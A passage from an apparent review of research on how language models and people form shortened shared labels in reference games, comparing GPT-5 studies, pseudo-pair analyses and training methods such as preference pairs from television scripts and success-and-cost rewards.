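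The overlap figures also make human pairs look less consistent than they were. A speaker who cuts a description from ten different words to five of the same ten scores only 0.5, while one who sends the same 57 words again scores 1. Human pairs shortened their descriptions and GPT-5 pairs did not, so part of the gap between their scores comes from the formula. The comparison between human pairs and mixed pairs is more reliable, because the mixed pairs shortened their messages less and still scored lower.

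The descriptions differed in kind as well as in length. Jones and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort them into analogies, such as "the ice skater", accounts of geometric shapes, and mixtures of the two. In human pairs, 68% were analogies and 12% were geometric. In GPT-5 pairs, 5% were analogies, 38% were geometric and 57% were mixtures. When a person was paired with GPT-5, 24% were analogies. In the published examples, people often offered GPT-5 a short label and GPT-5 did not adopt it.

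Partners who are forming a convention should keep a description that worked and change one that failed. In most combinations of speaker and listener, successive descriptions were more alike after a correct choice than after an error. The exception was GPT-5 describing figures to a person, where the difference was not significant. Because the roles alternated, the description that had worked was often the other player's. If that player was another copy of GPT-5, the description was already in GPT-5's style, but adopting a person's label would have meant giving up a long geometric description. Jones and colleagues suggest that mixed pairs could have done so badly because GPT-5 didn't respond to success. The analysis was exploratory, and it is confounded by how easy the figures are to describe, since easy figures would tend to produce both correct choices and stable wording.

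People also behaved differently with GPT-5, sending it longer messages than they sent to other people, perhaps because they suspected a machine, as 83% of GPT-5's partners did by the end, or because they were responding to the long messages they received. In *Human Alignment*, Cazalets, Janssens and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which two players try to arrive at the same word. They found that people changed their strategy when they played with a language model, whether or not they knew what their partner was. So the low scores of mixed pairs also reflect changes in people's behavior.

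Mixed pairs had similar trouble with a different task in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), where people and an AI model worked together on a puzzle. Most of the noun phrases for the pieces came from the model alone, and the partners' shared vocabulary was small and shrank from trial to trial. Yet most of the phrases people used also appeared in the model's messages, so the mismatch came largely from the model using many more expressions than its partner.

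### A prompt for humanlike messages

GPT-5 might have confused people simply because its messages were long and full of geometry. Jones and colleagues tested this in a second experiment by telling GPT-5 to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and make them shorter as the game went on. They tried this prompt in games between copies of GPT-5 and reworded it until the descriptions resembled human ones. A first description might begin with "leaping dancer" and then list the head, arms and legs, and by the fifth block only "leaping dancer" would remain.

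They then ran 39 games between a person and GPT-5 with the new prompt, 39 with the original prompt and 32 between two people. The new prompt changed the style as intended. With it, descriptions in the mixed pairs were no longer than those in human pairs, and the proportions of analogies and geometry were close to the human ones. GPT-5 also began to keep more of its wording after a success. Of the people who played with this version, 59% thought it was human, which was no different from guessing. For the original, 12% did.

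Accuracy improved slightly, just reaching statistical significance (p = 0.04), while the rise in overlap was not significant. The mixed pairs remained well behind human pairs on both measures, most clearly in accuracy. With the same prompt, two copies of GPT-5 used short messages, repeated their wording and reached very high accuracy, but Jones and colleagues ran those games while developing the prompt and had not preregistered a prediction about them.

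The experiment therefore rules out long messages as the main cause of the trouble. It also weakens the idea that people did badly because they knew they were talking to a machine, since most of them did not think they were. Jones and colleagues propose that people and GPT-5 see the figures differently. That could be the cause, but a less interesting possibility is that GPT-5 misperceives some silhouettes. Two copies would make the same mistakes and could agree on a label that a person would find baffling. The way the prompt was developed may have made this worse, because every trial version had a copy of GPT-5 as its audience.

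Accuracy averaged over both roles cannot show whether people misunderstood GPT-5's labels or GPT-5 misunderstood theirs. Separate figures for each role would help. Games with everyday objects that GPT-5 recognises reliably would also help, because if mixed pairs still did worse, poor perception of silhouettes could not be the reason.

One result shows that models can form conventions with people. Jones and colleagues note that researchers trained a model for both success and brevity, and it formed conventions with human listeners, although it only acted as the speaker.

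### Why results for pairs of models conflict

GPT-5 pairs improved from 56% to 99% in the tangram game, while GPT-5.2 pairs fell from 92% to 77% in Zeng and colleagues' basket game. The newer model ended up worse, but the two games differed in almost every respect.

| | Tangram game | Basket game |
|---|---|---|
| Model and reasoning effort | GPT-5, low | GPT-5.2, none |
| Items | 10 silhouettes | 12 pictures of baskets |
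| Roles | Swapped every turn | Fixed |
| Communication | One description, then a choice | Free conversation |
| How the speaker finds the target | The software marks it each turn | The speaker works through a grid of twelve |
| Feedback | Target and choice, after every turn | Score, after every twelve baskets |
| Times each item came up | 5 | 4 |

Some of these differences explain why one group improved. Human pairs started at about 80% in both games, so the two were about equally hard for people. The models found the silhouettes much harder, starting at 56% on them and 92% on the baskets, so they had much more room to improve on the silhouettes.

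The way the speaker found the target might explain why GPT-5.2 declined, though the starting point does not. Part of the decline came from speakers that described baskets in the wrong order or lost track of which basket came next. Speakers in the tangram game could not make these mistakes, because a green box marked the target on every turn. If these mistakes caused most of the decline, it is better evidence of how well models keep their place in a long task than of how well they form conventions.

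The timing of feedback probably matters too. After each tangram turn, both copies of GPT-5 had the description and the figure it referred to in their history. When the figure came up again, the listener could look for similar words in that history and choose the same figure. In the basket game, partners learned how well they had done only after placing all twelve baskets, and the models could no longer see the earlier pictures.

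The later basket games support this explanation, though other changes to the setup may have helped. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 could see the earlier pictures with the placements marked, and their accuracy stayed high even though the pairs still discussed the baskets at length. So neither the baskets nor the free conversation is enough to cause a decline.

Reasoning effort is another possible explanation. GPT-5 used some reasoning in the tangram game, and GPT-5.2 did not decline steadily in the basket games it played with reasoning switched on, but there were too few of those games to draw a conclusion.

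Free conversation has little effect on how well people understand a first description. *TRACE* reports that in the first block of the online tangram games that Hawkins and colleagues analysed, listeners who sent a message chose correctly 80% of the time and those who said nothing 77%, a difference that was not significant. But listeners chose whether to speak, and may have done so mainly when a description was unclear. Conversation could also affect models differently, since in the basket game they used much of it to confirm what they had already understood.

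None of these studies compared fixed and alternating roles with everything else held constant. Alternation could plausibly help, because each partner has to label figures that the other has already described, and so has a reason to adopt the other's words. It does not make GPT-5 brief, since its messages stayed long in Jones and colleagues' games and in Wang and colleagues' games, where players swapped roles after each correct guess. Researchers also have not tested the effect of the items on their own, which would require the same model to play both games under the same rules.

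A third study found hardly any improvement. Zhao and Conwell (2025), in *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game*, had GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash play six rounds with the tangram set that Hawkins and colleagues used. The models' accuracy stayed between 10% and 30%, where guessing would give about 8%, while human pairs improved from 78% to 96%. The models had the whole conversation and regular reports of their accuracy, and their first descriptions seemed mostly correct, so the listeners may have been unable to match good descriptions to the silhouettes. This result is weak evidence against Jones and colleagues, because a pair that rarely succeeds has few working labels to keep. Still, it means that their finding should not be extended from GPT-5 to other models.

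### Comparing partners with strangers

Wang and colleagues present the most serious challenge to the view that models form conventions with each other. They compared real pairs of GPT-5 players with pseudo-pairs, in which the two players come from different games. If copies of GPT-5 form conceptual pacts, the real pairs should share more wording than the pseudo-pairs.

The players saw a board of 20 coloured tangram pieces, and a round lasted until the listener found the target. Wang and colleagues matched rounds from 42 human games, and separately from 45 games between copies of GPT-5, as follows:

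1. Take a pair, A, and keep the rounds in which both players said something.
2. For each of these rounds, search the game of another pair, B, for a round about the same target at nearly the same point in the game. For GPT-5, the target has to be the same piece, while for people it only has to have the same outline. The two rounds can be at most one position apart under the strictest settings and two under the others.
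3. Look first for rounds with a similar number of turns and the same outcome. If there are none, drop the limit on turns, and if that is not enough, drop the requirement about the outcome.
4. Of the rounds that qualify, choose the one with the lowest mismatch score and remove it from the pool.
5. Repeat this for every possible B, join A to the one with the highest total score, and use neither pair again.

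Under the strictest settings, the mismatch score is 1.5 × the difference in position, plus the differences in total turns, in the speaker's turns and in the listener's turns. A further term for the outcome doesn't affect which round is chosen at this step. For example, a candidate at the same position as A's round but with an extra listener turn scores 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. If another candidate comes one position later and has one extra turn from each player, it scores 1.5 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 5.5, so the procedure chooses the first candidate for its lower score.

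The last step is odd because it selects for the highest total mismatch score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a high total can mean either that two games have many rounds in common, which is desirable, or that the matches are poor. The limits in the second step keep this problem small. No two matched rounds were more than two positions apart, and 82% of the GPT-5 matches and 42% of the human ones were at exactly the same position. The procedure produced 20 pseudo-pairs for GPT-5, with 238 rounds, and 21 for people, with 204 rounds.

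Wang and colleagues then looked for expressions that both players in a pair had used. They discarded very common words and grouped close variants, so "the angular piece" and "angular shape" counted as the same expression. Finally, they compared how often turns contained a shared expression in real pairs and in pseudo-pairs.

They report the result as an odds ratio, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A ratio of 1 would mean that real pairs and pseudo-pairs have the same odds. For people, the ratio was 6.85 (95% interval 6.51 to 7.20). About one in five turns in a real human game contained a shared expression. The share rose from about 10% in the first few rounds to over 30% by round 30, while in the pseudo-pairs it stayed close to zero.

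The ratio for GPT-5 was 1.26, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.61. Because the interval includes 1, the data do not show that sharing a history made a difference. Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 succeeds without forming conceptual pacts.

The change in length supports the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues divided each game into ten equal parts. Halfway through, people used about half as many content words per round as in the first part, and by the ninth part about 30% as many. GPT-5 stayed at about 90% throughout. It also took about two turns per round from beginning to end, but it could hardly have taken fewer, because the rules required the speaker to give a description and the listener to make an announcement before each guess.

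Wang and colleagues accept that GPT-5's descriptions may have been long because nobody told it to be brief, but they argue that this doesn't explain why real partners shared no more wording than strangers. Two partners can use long descriptions and still come to favour words that other pairs don't use.

### How far the pseudo-pairs settle the matter

The test shows convincingly that overlap is poor evidence of a pact between two copies of one model, but it is less convincing as evidence that no pact formed. Pseudo-pairs of GPT-5 already scored about 98%, so even an odds ratio of 1.61, the top of the interval, would raise the score by less than one percentage point. Another analysis, of the amount of shared wording in each round, found somewhat more in real pairs of GPT-5 than in pseudo-pairs in the middle of the game. Wang and colleagues therefore allow that history makes a marginal difference.

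The true difference between GPT-5 and people is probably smaller than the difference between the two ratios. Every GPT-5 pair saw boards from the same human session, and the matching required exactly the same piece, so two strangers were describing the same object in nearly the same surroundings. Human strangers might have been describing pieces of different colours or sizes. Real human games also averaged 78 rounds, against 10 for the human pseudo-pairs, so real partners had more chances to build up shared expressions. These differences may have inflated the human ratio of 6.85, but they are unlikely to account for all of it.

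GPT-5 also had fewer chances to build on an earlier description, since each piece was the target only 1.72 times per game on average, compared with 3.93 for people. Wang and colleagues tested only one model. They ruled out GPT-4o because it kept revealing the codes that identified the pieces, and Llama 3.2 Vision because it could not read them.

A more basic problem is that copies of the same model may all settle on the same labels. Suppose that every pair of GPT-5 copies began with a long description of a shape and ended by calling it "the crown". Each pair would have adapted interactively by shortening its language in response to success, but the pseudo-pairs would share the label too, so the test would detect nothing specific to a partner. Conventions usually differ between pairs of people because the people differ, but with copies of one model, the test can detect a convention only if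 chance events in the game lead different pairs to different labels.

### What the rise in accuracy could mean

If GPT-5's wording and its copy's understanding of it both came entirely from training, two copies should understand each other from the first turn. That is roughly what happened in Wang and colleagues' games, where GPT-5 succeeded in 96% of the first 20 rounds. The pieces had different colours, and descriptions such as "lime-green three-pronged crown" were easy to match to them, so the players hardly needed a shared history. In Jones and colleagues' games, the first descriptions failed 44% of the time. Something during the game then raised accuracy to 99%, and Jones and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-5 pairs build real conventions from context.

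A simpler explanation is that the listener learned which description went with which figure. This requires a speaker that repeats itself and a listener that remembers, but no agreement between them. Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, found that models can learn this way from conversations they don't take part in. They gave four openly released models, including Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 VL 32B, transcripts of ten tangram games between people. The right answer followed each description, and the models had to identify the next target.

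The models did only slightly better than chance when they saw no history. Accuracy rose to about 80% when they saw the earlier trials from the same game, but reached only 30% to 50% with trials from other games, even though those trials included the same tangrams. It also stayed low when Tan and colleagues removed only the earlier descriptions of the target. The models were therefore using what the people in that game had called the shape. In that sense their understanding was specific to a partnership, although they had taken no part in it.

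The same process could produce most of the improvement in the GPT-5 pairs. It would explain why accuracy jumped from 56% to 86% after each figure had appeared just once, and why it rose while the descriptions stayed at almost 60 words. It might also explain why mixed pairs improved less, since people are unlikely to remember ten descriptions that long and tend to change labels between turns. The explanation fits the second experiment less well, because people still had trouble there even though GPT-5's labels were short enough for anyone to remember.

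Some of the improvement may also have come from getting better at the task in general. Ji and colleagues controlled for this in a study of people by making five of the ten tangrams the target in every block and the other five only once. Accuracy, brevity and speed improved much more for the repeated tangrams, so the human gains depended on having discussed those particular shapes. Jones and colleagues repeated all ten figures, so their results can't separate general improvement from learning about particular figures. This matters for models because Tan and colleagues found that model accuracy rose somewhat with more examples, even from unrelated games.

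Researchers could test Jones and colleagues' interpretation more directly by taking a description from the last block of one GPT-5 game and giving it to a listener with the history of another. If accuracy stayed near 99%, different pairs would have arrived at much the same descriptions, with nothing specific to a partnership. If it fell towards 56%, the listener would have been relying on what its own partner had said. The best descriptions to test would be the short labels that GPT-5 pairs produced under the humanlike prompt, because they come closest to ad hoc conventions, although GPT-5 was following an instruction when it shortened them.

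Even a clear result would apply only to copies of a single model. The few games that Zeng and colleagues ran between different models mostly went badly, as expected if partners need compatible ways of seeing, but the performance of identical copies also declined in that setup. Games between different models under Jones and colleagues' rules would show whether GPT-5 has trouble with people in particular or with any partner other than a copy of itself.

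## The view that examples from human dialogue can teach adaptation

Jones and colleagues got GPT-5 to use short labels by describing in the prompt how it should talk. Developers could instead train this habit into a model. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, argue that human text already contains the examples this training needs. They collected places in television scripts where a character mentions something again in fewer words, and trained two small open models to prefer the shorter mention. Both models then shortened their messages in a reference game they hadn't been trained on, though they still used far more words than people do.

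On this view, pretraining did not teach models to shorten repeated references because it rewards doing so too weakly. Later mentions make up a small part of any text, so a model that predicts the rest well loses little accuracy by predicting the full phrase again. When a model is trained on two versions of a line that differ only in how they refer back, it can improve only in how it refers back.

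### A forerunner built for one game

Takmaz, Giulianelli and colleagues (2020), in *Refer, Reuse, Reduce*, showed that a small network could learn to shorten its repeated descriptions from human examples of a single task. They used PhotoBook, a collection of 2,500 chat games in which two players work out over five rounds which photographs they have in common. They extracted 16,525 reference chains from it, each containing the successive descriptions of one photograph in one game. After the network was trained on these chains, its descriptions went from 11.3 tokens at the first mention to 7.2 at later ones, while people's went from 11.3 to 8.3. A version that could not see earlier descriptions stayed at nearly 14 tokens.

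A separate program given the shorter descriptions picked the right photograph out of six for 92% of the later mentions, compared with 90% when the network repeated its first description. The network also made compounds as people do, turning "lady with basket" into "basket lady".

Takmaz and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the interactive side of reference. Their network received the previous description from a human game and wrote the next one, so it never had to respond to a listener. The network was also useful only for PhotoBook. Hua and colleagues wanted a general chat model to learn adaptation from one kind of dialogue and apply it in another.

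### Turning scripts into preference pairs

Hua and colleagues ran 2,000 television scripts through coreference software, which links phrases that refer to the same thing. They kept the chains of linked phrases in which a later mention was more concise than the first, and used them to build two kinds of preference pair. Each pair consists of the conversation so far, a preferred next line and a dispreferred one.

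One set of 11,106 preference pairs teaches the model to shorten later mentions. The preferred line comes straight from the script, and the dispreferred line restores the wording of the first mention. These pairs come only from chains with at least two later mentions, so that the model is trained on short forms that persist.

A model trained on those pairs alone might learn that shorter is always better, and refer to "the parade" when the listener has not heard of any parade. The 10,135 pairs of the other kind guard against this. In them, the full first mention is the preferred response, and the rejected one already uses the later, shorter phrase.

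The table shows a pair that Hua and colleagues print from *Frasier*, an American comedy about a radio host. It also shows the first-mention pair that their procedure would make from the same scene.

| What the pair teaches | Conversation so far | Preferred | Dispreferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten a later mention | Frasier has told Roz about "the Seattle Christmas parade" | "see you at the parade" | "see you at the Seattle Christmas parade" |
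| Keep the first mention full | Roz has just asked about his plans for the weekend | "I'll be co-hosting the Seattle Christmas parade" | "I'll be co-hosting the parade" |

The example also shows how much such pairs differ from exchanges in a tangram game. Any English speaker can shorten "the Seattle Christmas parade" to "the parade" once it has been mentioned, whereas "the ice skater" depends on two people seeing a figure the same way. A scriptwriter wrote both sides of the conversation and expected viewers to understand the short phrase, so no listener had to accept it. The procedure also keeps only chains in which the phrases get shorter, which excludes cases where a speaker says more because the listener seems confused.

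### Teaching the model to mark what has come up before

Hua and colleagues also added a special token to the models' vocabulary, which the models should produce just before they mention something again. A model thus first marks the thing as already known, then chooses the wording. Further preference pairs train the models to use the token correctly. In some pairs, the dispreferred line lacks the token before a later mention, and in others it has the token before a first mention.

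A supervised stage introduces the marker before the preference training begins. The model sees lines from the scripts with the marker inserted. If it learned to predict those lines in the usual way, it would also pick up the style of television dialogue. Hua and colleagues therefore apply the usual prediction loss only to the markers, and at every other token they penalise the model for drifting from its original self:

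L = −(1/|M|) Σ_{t∈M} log π_θ(y_t | y_{<t}, x) + (ω/(|N| − |M|)) Σ_{t∉M} JSD(π_θ(· | y_{<t}, x), π_ref(· | y_{<t}, x))

Here x is the conversation so far, y is the target line, N is the set of its tokens and M the set of markers among them. The model in training is π_θ and the original is π_ref. The weight ω, set to 20, brings the two terms to about the same size. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

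JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m), where m = ½(p + q) and KL(p ‖ m) = Σ p log(p/m)

Hua and colleagues print a minus sign in m where the standard definition has a plus. This must be a misprint, because the difference between two distributions sums to zero, whereas a distribution must sum to one. In *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence*, Nielsen (2025) gives the standard form and notes that the divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. If the original model splits its probability evenly between two words and the new one splits it 80% to 20%, the divergence is about 0.05.

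### Why ordinary preference training was risky

The preference stage uses all the pairs. For any line y, let r(x, y) = β log [π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)], which is positive if training has made the line more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The constant β is 0.1. With y_w for the preferred line, y_l for the dispreferred one, and σ for the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the two candidate losses are:

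- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the common choice: −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))
- APO-zero, which Hua and colleagues used: −σ(r(x, y_w)) + σ(r(x, y_l))

DPO's loss depends only on the gap in r between the two lines. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the preferred line by 1 and of the dispreferred line by 5. Their r values become −0.1 and −0.5, so the gap grows from 0 to 0.4. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.51, even though the model is only about a third as likely as before to write the line it was supposed to learn.

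The lost probability moves to other responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39 at its lowest, and "No" and "Never" were among the words that gained. They found that the problem tends to be worse when the model represents the two responses similarly. Pairs of lines that differ by only one noun phrase or marker are therefore an obvious risk.

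*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced APO-zero, which scores the two lines separately. Its first term gets worse whenever the preferred line becomes less likely, which discourages displacement. Displacement can still happen because the other term may improve by more, as in the example above, where the first term worsens only from −0.5 to −0.475.

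D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also give a reason to use such similar lines. When two responses differ in many ways, the pair does not show which difference made one better, and in their experiments most of the improvement came from pairs with a clear, narrow contrast. But the narrow contrast that suits this lesson also makes DPO risky. This is a good but indirect argument for APO-zero, because Hua and colleagues do not report a comparison with a version trained with DPO.

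### A reference game with words

To test the result, Hua and colleagues designed a game without pictures, so that poor image recognition could not explain a model's failure. The speaker and listener see four cards naming similar household items, such as "laundry basket", "cleaning bucket", "kitchen broom" and "dustpan". The speaker has to describe one item without using any of the words on the cards. The game used 47 such sets, and each game had 24 turns in six repetitions, like Hua and Artzi's games with photographs. GPT-4o-mini played the listener. The speaker could use up to 15 words per description and was not told to shorten the descriptions over time.

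The models without the new training all failed to form conventions. They included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemma-2-9B-instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-instruct. Their messages often grew longer, and they kept using new words for items that had already come up. These models are from 2024, but GPT-5 also hardly shortened its descriptions in the games that Wang and colleagues ran.

Training changed both open models. Gemma's average message length fell from 42.1 characters in the first repetition to 31.0 in the sixth (26%), and Llama's fell from 48.4 to 41.6 (14%). By the end, both were adding less than one new word per description. People finished at 17.3 characters and 0.38 new words, so Gemma's final messages were still 1.8 times as long and Llama's 2.4 times.

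Accuracy rose as the messages got shorter and ended close to that of the original models. But in the first repetition, the trained models were slightly less accurate than the originals. Hua and colleagues note that this brought them closer to people. It could also mean that the training to be brief had partly affected first mentions, despite the pairs meant to prevent that.

In 30 games, Hua and colleagues sorted the changes from one repetition to the next by type.

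| Type of change | People | Gemma, trained | Llama, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a phrase and keeps the rest | 66% | 62% | 43% |
| Says the same thing in a more concise way | 19% | 11% | 35% |
| Describes a different feature | 15% | 26% | 21% |

Gemma's description of a kettle began as "The metal thing with the handle that you put water in", then became "The metal pot with the handle" and eventually "The pot". People mostly shorten descriptions the same way, by dropping phrases. Switching to a new feature of the object can also save words, but it gives the listener something new to work out.

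Some games went badly. In one, the trained Gemma sent "The round, open container, bigger than a cup" for a bowl all six times. In another, it gave made-up positions for items that existed only as words on cards, such as "behind the pipes" for an electric generator. In a game with the trained Llama, the first message for a steam iron described a clothesline.

### The people left out of the comparison

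The human figures come from 200 games in which a person described items to a GPT model without knowing that the listener was a machine. Participants earned a small bonus for each correct choice, and the instructions did not mention efficiency or adaptation. According to Hua and colleagues, some participants thought the instructions required them to change their wording every time. To find these people, the researchers averaged the number of new words per description over the last three repetitions, fitted a statistical model that divided the games into three groups, and removed the group with the most new words, which contained 71 games (35.5%).

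The removed speakers may well have misread the rules, which would make them a poor standard for a model. But the researchers identified the misreading from the same behaviour they then compared, so removing the least consistent speakers was bound to make the rest look consistent. The removed group also wrote longer messages and made more mistakes, so excluding them shortened the human messages and raised human accuracy. The researchers kept all the models' games, including those with erratic wording.

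The 17.3 characters and 0.38 new words therefore describe people who settled on stable wording, so the gap between the models and an average participant must be smaller than these figures suggest. The exclusion also weakens the claim that the game consistently brings out conventions in people, since more than a third of them did not show the expected pattern. Playing with a machine listener doesn't seem to be the reason, because the same rule picked out 30.6% of the games in a pilot with 49 pairs of people. Asking participants after the game what they thought the rules were would have identified misreadings without using the outcome. None of this affects the comparison between the trained models and their originals, which is the better evidence that the training worked.

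### Answers based on documents

Hua and colleagues also tested the models on conversations closer to everyday use, in which a human agent uses a public document to answer a user's questions on subjects such as social security and motor vehicles. They selected 481 replies in which the agent referred back to something with a phrase at least two words shorter than before. The model had to write each reply, often starting from the agent's opening words so that it would mention the same thing. In one case, a user wants to open a snowmobile dealership and asks how big the "official registered dealer sign" has to be. A model that has adapted would start with "your sign".

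GPT-4o compared two replies at a time and judged which referred back more concisely. Most comparisons were ties. In the rest, the trained Gemma beat the original 121 times and lost 45 times, and the trained Llama won 135 and lost 46. GPT-4o's judgments agreed reasonably well with the researchers' own on a sample of 200 comparisons.

Hua and colleagues compare the model's replies with human ones and calculate a competence rate, the share of decided comparisons in which the model was at least as concise as the person. Training raised the rate from 71.9% to 79.1% for Gemma and from 66.0% to 75.3% for Llama. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which did not receive the training, scored 63.8% and 59.0%. The judge assessed only brevity, so a reply too vague for the user to follow could still win. Each test also covered a single turn, much like the training pairs, and had no partner to respond.

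### What each part of the training contributed

To find out which steps mattered, Hua and colleagues trained versions that left some out. The table shows how these versions did on the document task.

| Version | Gemma competence rate | Llama competence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 66.0% |
| Supervised training only | 67.9% | 64.3% |
| Preference training only | 80.5% | 74.7% |
| Without the marker | 74.9% | 71.7% |
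| Without the penalty for drifting | 75.4% | 72.0% |
| Full method | 79.1% | 75.3% |

The supervised-only version was trained to predict the shorter mentions, with no dispreferred lines and no marker. It did worse than the original model on the document task, and in the game it repeatedly copied its first description. This suggests one possible reason pretraining might fail to teach adaptation. Predicting examples of shortening may not be enough, even when researchers select them, and the model may also need to be trained against using the full phrase. However, the full method's supervised stage was brief, with at most 300 updates of 16 examples each. If the supervised-only version had a similar schedule, longer training might have improved its results.

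Preference training alone did about as well as the full method on the document task, but it failed in the game. Gemma's messages got longer and its accuracy fell by up to 8%, while Llama was still adding 1.5 new words per description at the end. So a model can learn to refer back briefly in a single reply without learning to settle on an expression over many turns. High scores on the document task are weak evidence that a model can form ad hoc conventions.

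Without the penalty for drifting, Llama produced shorter messages overall than with the full method. But the messages were short from the start and barely changed, and the listener made more mistakes. Someone who looked only at final length would have ranked this version best.

### Examples in the prompt

Human-style examples can also go into the prompt, without changing the model's weights. Hua and colleagues tried a prompt with an explanation of what a convention is and several examples of descriptions getting shorter, such as "the ceramic vase with floral patterns" becoming "the floral ceramic vase" and then "the ceramic one". In the game, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained much less consistent than people. On the documents, Claude improved from 63.8% to 68.2% and GPT-4o from 59.0% to 62.7%, both well below the trained models. Other prompts for the word game gave much the same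 results as Hua and Artzi's prompts had with images.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompting is not a shortcut to adaptation. That conclusion is too strong for Claude in the game, because a few examples brought its consistency close to the human level. More capable models may need less than the two small models did, and later models might respond to such examples even better.

Unlike prompting, training can damage a model's other abilities. On MixEval-Hard, a broad test of general ability scored out of 100, Gemma gained 0.2 points and Llama lost 0.8. By comparison, a version of the same Llama that Nvidia had trained for mathematics and reasoning lost 6.3. The damage therefore appears slight, although this kind of test would not show whether a model had begun to refer to things too vaguely in long explanations.

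### Shortening without weighing cost and benefit

Hua and colleagues write that models have "no awareness" of the trade-offs that lead people to form conventions, and that this training only helps them "learn the data distribution better".

The published games support the point about awareness. When the trained Gemma called a laundry basket "The big, open container with the handle", the listener chose the cleaning bucket. Gemma sent the same message the next time. In another game, the listener found the butter dish from "The square thing", but Gemma then went back to "The square thing that holds the yellow food". A speaker who weighed effort against success would have had reason to change the message that failed and keep the short one that worked. These are only two examples, and the repeated message for the basket did work the second time. But Gemma had little chance to learn this kind of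 adjustment from its training, because the pairs don't systematically show whether a listener had understood.

The remark about the data distribution is less accurate. The version that copied itself was the one trained to predict human lines, which fitted the distribution most directly. The preference stage instead pushes the model away from full phrases that people do sometimes repeat. The shorter phrase is preferred in every pair about a later mention, so the pairs impose a crude penalty on length, but only for repeat mentions. On the documents, the trained Gemma was more concise than the human agent 109 times and less concise 97 times, even though the agent had already shortened the phrase in every test case.

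Preferring shorter phrases gives much the same result as weighing a phrase's length against how much it helps the listener, as long as a shorter phrase will do. The results differ when the listener misunderstands and the speaker should say more. Hua and colleagues leave this kind of adaptation to future work. Human dialogue has plenty of such repairs, so researchers could build training pairs that prefer a longer mention after a sign of confusion. But the model would still be learning what other speakers did with other listeners. To find out whether its own words are enough for its current listener, it needs a score that depends on what that listener does. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* therefore replaces human reference chains with simulated games.

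## The view that adaptation needs a reward for success and a price on words

Talking takes people time and effort, and misunderstandings take more. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025), Vaduguru, Hua, Artzi and Fried treat these as the two pressures that lead people to use short, shared labels, and they build a version of each into a model's training. They had models play reference games with each other and trained the speaker to prefer the shortest descriptions that its listener understood. In later games with people, the speaker's messages shrank by up to 41% while listeners made fewer mistakes.

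An experiment on people suggests that pressure to be understood and pressure to be brief both matter. Kanwal, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *Zipf's Law of Abbreviation and the Principle of Least Effort*, taught 124 people the names of two alien plants, one of which came up three times as often as the other. Each plant had its own long name, "zopekil" or "zopudon", and both shared the short name "zop". In one condition, pairs of participants named the plants for each other. Each letter took 1.2 seconds to send, and the fastest and most accurate pair won a bonus. These pairs came to use "zop" for the common plant and the full name for the rare one. In the other three conditions, which lacked the time pressure, the need for accuracy, or both, participants did not develop this pattern.

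The parallel with reference games is partial. The two plants had only one short name between them, whereas every figure in a tangram game can have its own short label.

### How a constant price leads to shorter messages

It is not obvious why a cost that stays the same should make messages shrink over time. *From partners to populations* (2021) offers an explanation in the form of a mathematical model, which gives each utterance u about an object o a utility:

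U(u; o) = (1 − w) log L(o | u) − w c(u)

L(o | u) is the probability that the listener picks o after hearing u, c(u) is the number of words in u, and w, between 0 and 1, sets how much using few words matters compared with being understood. The speaker's beliefs about what the words mean to this listener change, but w stays fixed.

In one simulation, a speaker has two words that might suit the target, which is one of two objects. At first, the speaker thinks each word has a 55% chance of meaning the target to this listener, so a single word has a 45% chance of pointing to the wrong object. If the speaker uses both words and they conflict, the listener ignores them, so the two words mislead the listener only if both have the wrong meaning. The chance of that is 0.45 × 0.45, or about 20%, which makes the second word worth the penalty for using it.

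After several successes, the speaker might be 95% sure of each word. One word would then mislead the listener 5% of the time, and two words would do so 0.25% of the time. The second word used to reduce the risk by 25 percentage points but now reduces it by fewer than five, so the speaker drops it. Over 1,000 simulated games, the average message shrank from about 1.5 words to about one.

If this account is right, a speaker only has to choose the message that best balances being understood against using few words, given what it has learned about the listener. It doesn't need a separate rule for shortening its messages.

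In an earlier project, *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019) put that learning into a neural network's weights. They adjusted an image-captioning network slightly after every trial of a game with a person. They trained it on each full description and on the noun phrases within it, so that "two men are sitting on a bench" also made "two men" and "a bench" more likely names for the picture. To stop a few examples from overwriting the network's earlier training, they penalised changes in how it captioned other pictures. Communication with human partners became more accurate and more efficient. But a chat service that worked this way would have to keep separate weights for every conversation. Vaduguru and colleagues instead finish training beforehand, and their speaker then adapts in context.

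### Learning from simulated games

The speaker and the listener both started as Gemma-3-12B in its pretrained form, without instruction tuning. Each game had four pictures and 20 trials, so every picture was the target five times. A trial went as follows:

1. The speaker receives the pictures, the history of the game and the target, and produces four different descriptions.
2. The listener receives the same pictures and history, and guesses the target separately from each description.
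3. The software picks one of the four descriptions at random, adds it to the history with the listener's guess, and moves on to the next target.

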